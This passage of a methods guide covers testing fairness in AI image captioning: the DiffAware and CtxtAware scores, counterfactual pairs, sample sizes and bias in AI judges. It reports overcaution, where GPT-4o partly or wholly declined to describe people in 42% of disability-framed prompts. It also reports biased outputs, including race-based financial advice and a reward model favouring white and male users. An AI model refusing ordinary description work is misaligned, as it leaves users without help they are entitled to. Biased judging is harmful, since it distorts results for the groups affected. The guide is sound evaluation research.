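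The benchmark has two scores. For questions where a difference between groups matters, let *A* be the number of correct answers, *B* the number that pick the wrong group and *C* the number that treat the groups the same. For questions where the groups should be treated the same, let *W* be the number of answers that pick one group.

DiffAware = *A* / (*A* + *B* + *C*)

CtxtAware = *A* / (*A* + *W*)

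DiffAware resembles recall and CtxtAware resembles precision. A model that always answers "the same" gets 0 for DiffAware, and one that always picks a group can't get more than 0.5 for CtxtAware. A developer needs both scores to detect both shortcuts.

Wang, Phan and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o scored 0.97 to 0.99 on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the newer ones. More capable models scored better on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. Four prompts that told models to avoid bias lowered DiffAware scores in nearly every case. With these prompts, some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation changed their answer to say that neither men nor women were.

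Training can have a similar side effect. Demir and colleagues trained a small model to respond consistently to their invariant pairs, while also training it on dependent ones. With their most elaborate method, the model correctly answered fewer of the questions that require a distinction than a model with ordinary training did. Its longer answers to dependent prompts were less affected, so the loss may be partly specific to multiple-choice questions.

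None of these questions involves describing a person, so a high score doesn't show that a model will write good captions. The scores also depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports that one model's DiffAware score on a single set ranged from 0.02 to 0.83 across 22 versions of the prompt. A developer should copy the design, giving equal attention to cases where a mention is right and cases where it is wrong, and test several wordings.

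The benchmark also provides some evidence on whether an ordered procedure helps. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether a difference between groups mattered before answering the question. Across ten models and the four value-based sets, this method gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 combinations.

That result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. Most of the models answered the first question badly. The right answer was "different" half the time, but Llama 3 8B chose it in at least 98.9% of cases on every set. GPT-5.6 Luna, a much newer model, chose it in 97% of cases on one set and 11% on another. DiffAware covers only the questions where a difference matters, so a model that leans towards "different" will tend to score higher on it. When Zhang and colleagues gave the models the correct answer to the first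 question, the final answers barely changed on two of the four sets. A developer who uses an ordered procedure should therefore score the relevance decision separately from the finished description.

### Testing with counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair tests consistency more directly. The developer changes one attribute of a person, keeps everything else the same and compares the two descriptions. Changing only one thing is hard in practice.

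Software can swap the words in text. Demir and colleagues' program for changing responses turns "she" into "he", uses the neighbouring words to decide whether "her" should become "him" or "his", and leaves phrases such as "White House" alone. But it doesn't change names, and it swaps the words for everyone in the text. A program like this can turn "Mary told her brother that she was late" into "Mary told his sister that he was late". A model's reaction to that sentence is weak evidence of how it treats men.

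Changing the person in a picture can also change the rest of the image. Fraser and Kiritchenko made their sets of four by generating one scene, asking the image generator for variations with a person of a different race or gender, and checking the results by eye. Small differences in the background were unavoidable. They argue that if such details increase a model's bias, that is a problem too. This is true, but the developer still won't know whether the model reacted to the person or the background.

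As controls, the developer can run the same picture through the model twice, to see how often the description changes by chance, and edit something unimportant, such as the colour of a jacket. If mentions of race appear or disappear as often after that edit as after a change to the person's race, the test hasn't shown that the model treats the groups differently.

Another option is to keep the picture and change only what the prompt says about the person. In *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026) asked 15 models to describe a picture, and then to describe it again "considering they may have" a particular condition. Gemma 3 4B added unsupported interpretations in 94% of the second descriptions, while GPT-4o wholly or partly declined to describe the person in 42%. This method avoids editing the image, but it tests how a model responds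 to an attribute it has been told about, not one it has seen.

Swapping an attribute can also change whether it is relevant. If a caption reports that a runner is the first woman in a men-only marathon, changing her to a man removes the news, so the two captions should differ. A better comparison is the first man in a women-only race. Annotators should therefore label relevance separately for each version.

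The developer should then read the full descriptions as well as count mentions. In one test by Demir and colleagues, a user who said they were white asked how to reach a savings goal, and the model replied that race had no bearing on it. When the user said they were Black, the model recommended Black-led institutions and promised that "disciplined saving" could close the gap in household assets. Both answers bring up race unnecessarily, so they would look the same in a count of mentions. The researchers had trained this model to predict similar words for both users, and it did well on multiple-choice tests of fairness.

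### How many images a test needs

Over-mention may be rare, so a small test can easily miss a difference between groups. Suppose a model needlessly mentions race for 5% of Black people and 2% of white people. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power), and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The usual formula for the number of images per group is:

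*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.05 and *p*₂ = 0.02, this gives 7.85 × 0.0671 / 0.0009, or about 585. A common refinement raises it slightly, so the developer should plan for about 590 images per group. With only 200 per group, the test would miss the difference about 63% of the time.

Race should be irrelevant in all 590 images, because they measure how often the AI mentions it unnecessarily. The developer needs a separate set of images in which race matters to measure recall, the share of those images where the AI mentions it. That set needs about 200 images per group to distinguish a recall of 90% from one of 80%.

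Counterfactual pairs can reduce the number of images needed. Suppose the model mentions race in both versions of 1.5% of pairs, in only the Black version of 3.5%, and in only the white version of 0.5%. The overall rates are still 5% for the Black versions and 2% for the white versions, but about 350 pairs are enough, which is 700 images instead of 1,180.

Near-duplicates, by contrast, increase the number of images needed. Wang, Phan and colleagues reworded 66 legal scenarios to make 2,000 questions, and their statistics allowed for the fact that a model that gets one version wrong will probably get the others wrong too. Ten photographs of one scene raise the same problem. If the correlation between captions of the same scene is 0.3, the developer needs 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as many images, or about 2,200 per group, so it is usually better to find more scenes.

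### Automatic metrics and AI judges

Reading thousands of captions by hand is tedious, but the usual automatic metrics can't distinguish a relevant mention of race, gender or age from an irrelevant one, because they ignore the page where the picture appears. *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (Kreiss et al., 2022) discusses this problem for "referenceless" metrics, which score a caption without comparing it with one written by a person. CLIPScore, for example, measures how well a caption matches its picture, so "A Black doctor talks to a patient" gets the same score beside a clinic's opening hours as in an article about Black women in medicine.

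CLIPScore can also fail to reflect large changes in what captions mention. When the stricter prompt in the study by Lin and colleagues cut gendered words in clear cases from 80% to 55%, CLIPScore fell only from 0.316 to 0.315. METEOR, which compares captions with human ones, rose slightly.

A list of words such as "Black" and "woman" finds mentions more directly, but many words have several meanings. Wang and colleagues searched 14,560 machine-written captions for demeaning words. They found 28 captions when they took each word in its most common sense, 7 when every sense of a word had to be demeaning, and 613 when one demeaning sense was enough. Their resources also lacked terms such as "non-binary". A word list is therefore best for finding possible mentions, which a person or a model can then check.

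AI judges can read a caption in context, but they don't always agree with each other. Demir and colleagues had three models rate responses from 0 to 4 on criteria that included unnecessary comments about race or gender. For invariant prompts, all three gave the same rating 81% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.26, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

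These two figures are compatible because most of the ratings were near the top of the scale. Suppose two judges each approve 95% of captions. They would agree 90.5% of the time by chance (0.95² + 0.05²). If they actually agree 93% of the time, a simple kappa is (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.26. The judges may rarely flag the same captions, and the developer cares most about the flagged ones.

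A model used to judge answers can be biased too. Demir and colleagues also tested a reward model, which scores answers during training, by giving it identical answers to prompts that differed only in the person's race or gender. It scored the answer higher for the white person in 69% of comparisons and for the man in 74%.

Even a small bias in the judge could create a false difference between groups. Suppose a captioning model needlessly mentions race in 2% of captions for both Black and white people, and the judge catches every case. If the judge also wrongly flags 3% of the remaining captions of Black people but none of those of white people, it will report rates of about 5% for Black people and 2% for white people. The 590 images were meant to detect a gap of this size, and a larger sample would only make the false result look more certain.

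The developer should therefore compare the judge's decisions with people's, as Panda and colleagues did using annotators with lived experience of disability. For mentions of race, gender or age, reviewers should read both flagged and unflagged captions and calculate the judge's error rates separately for each group.
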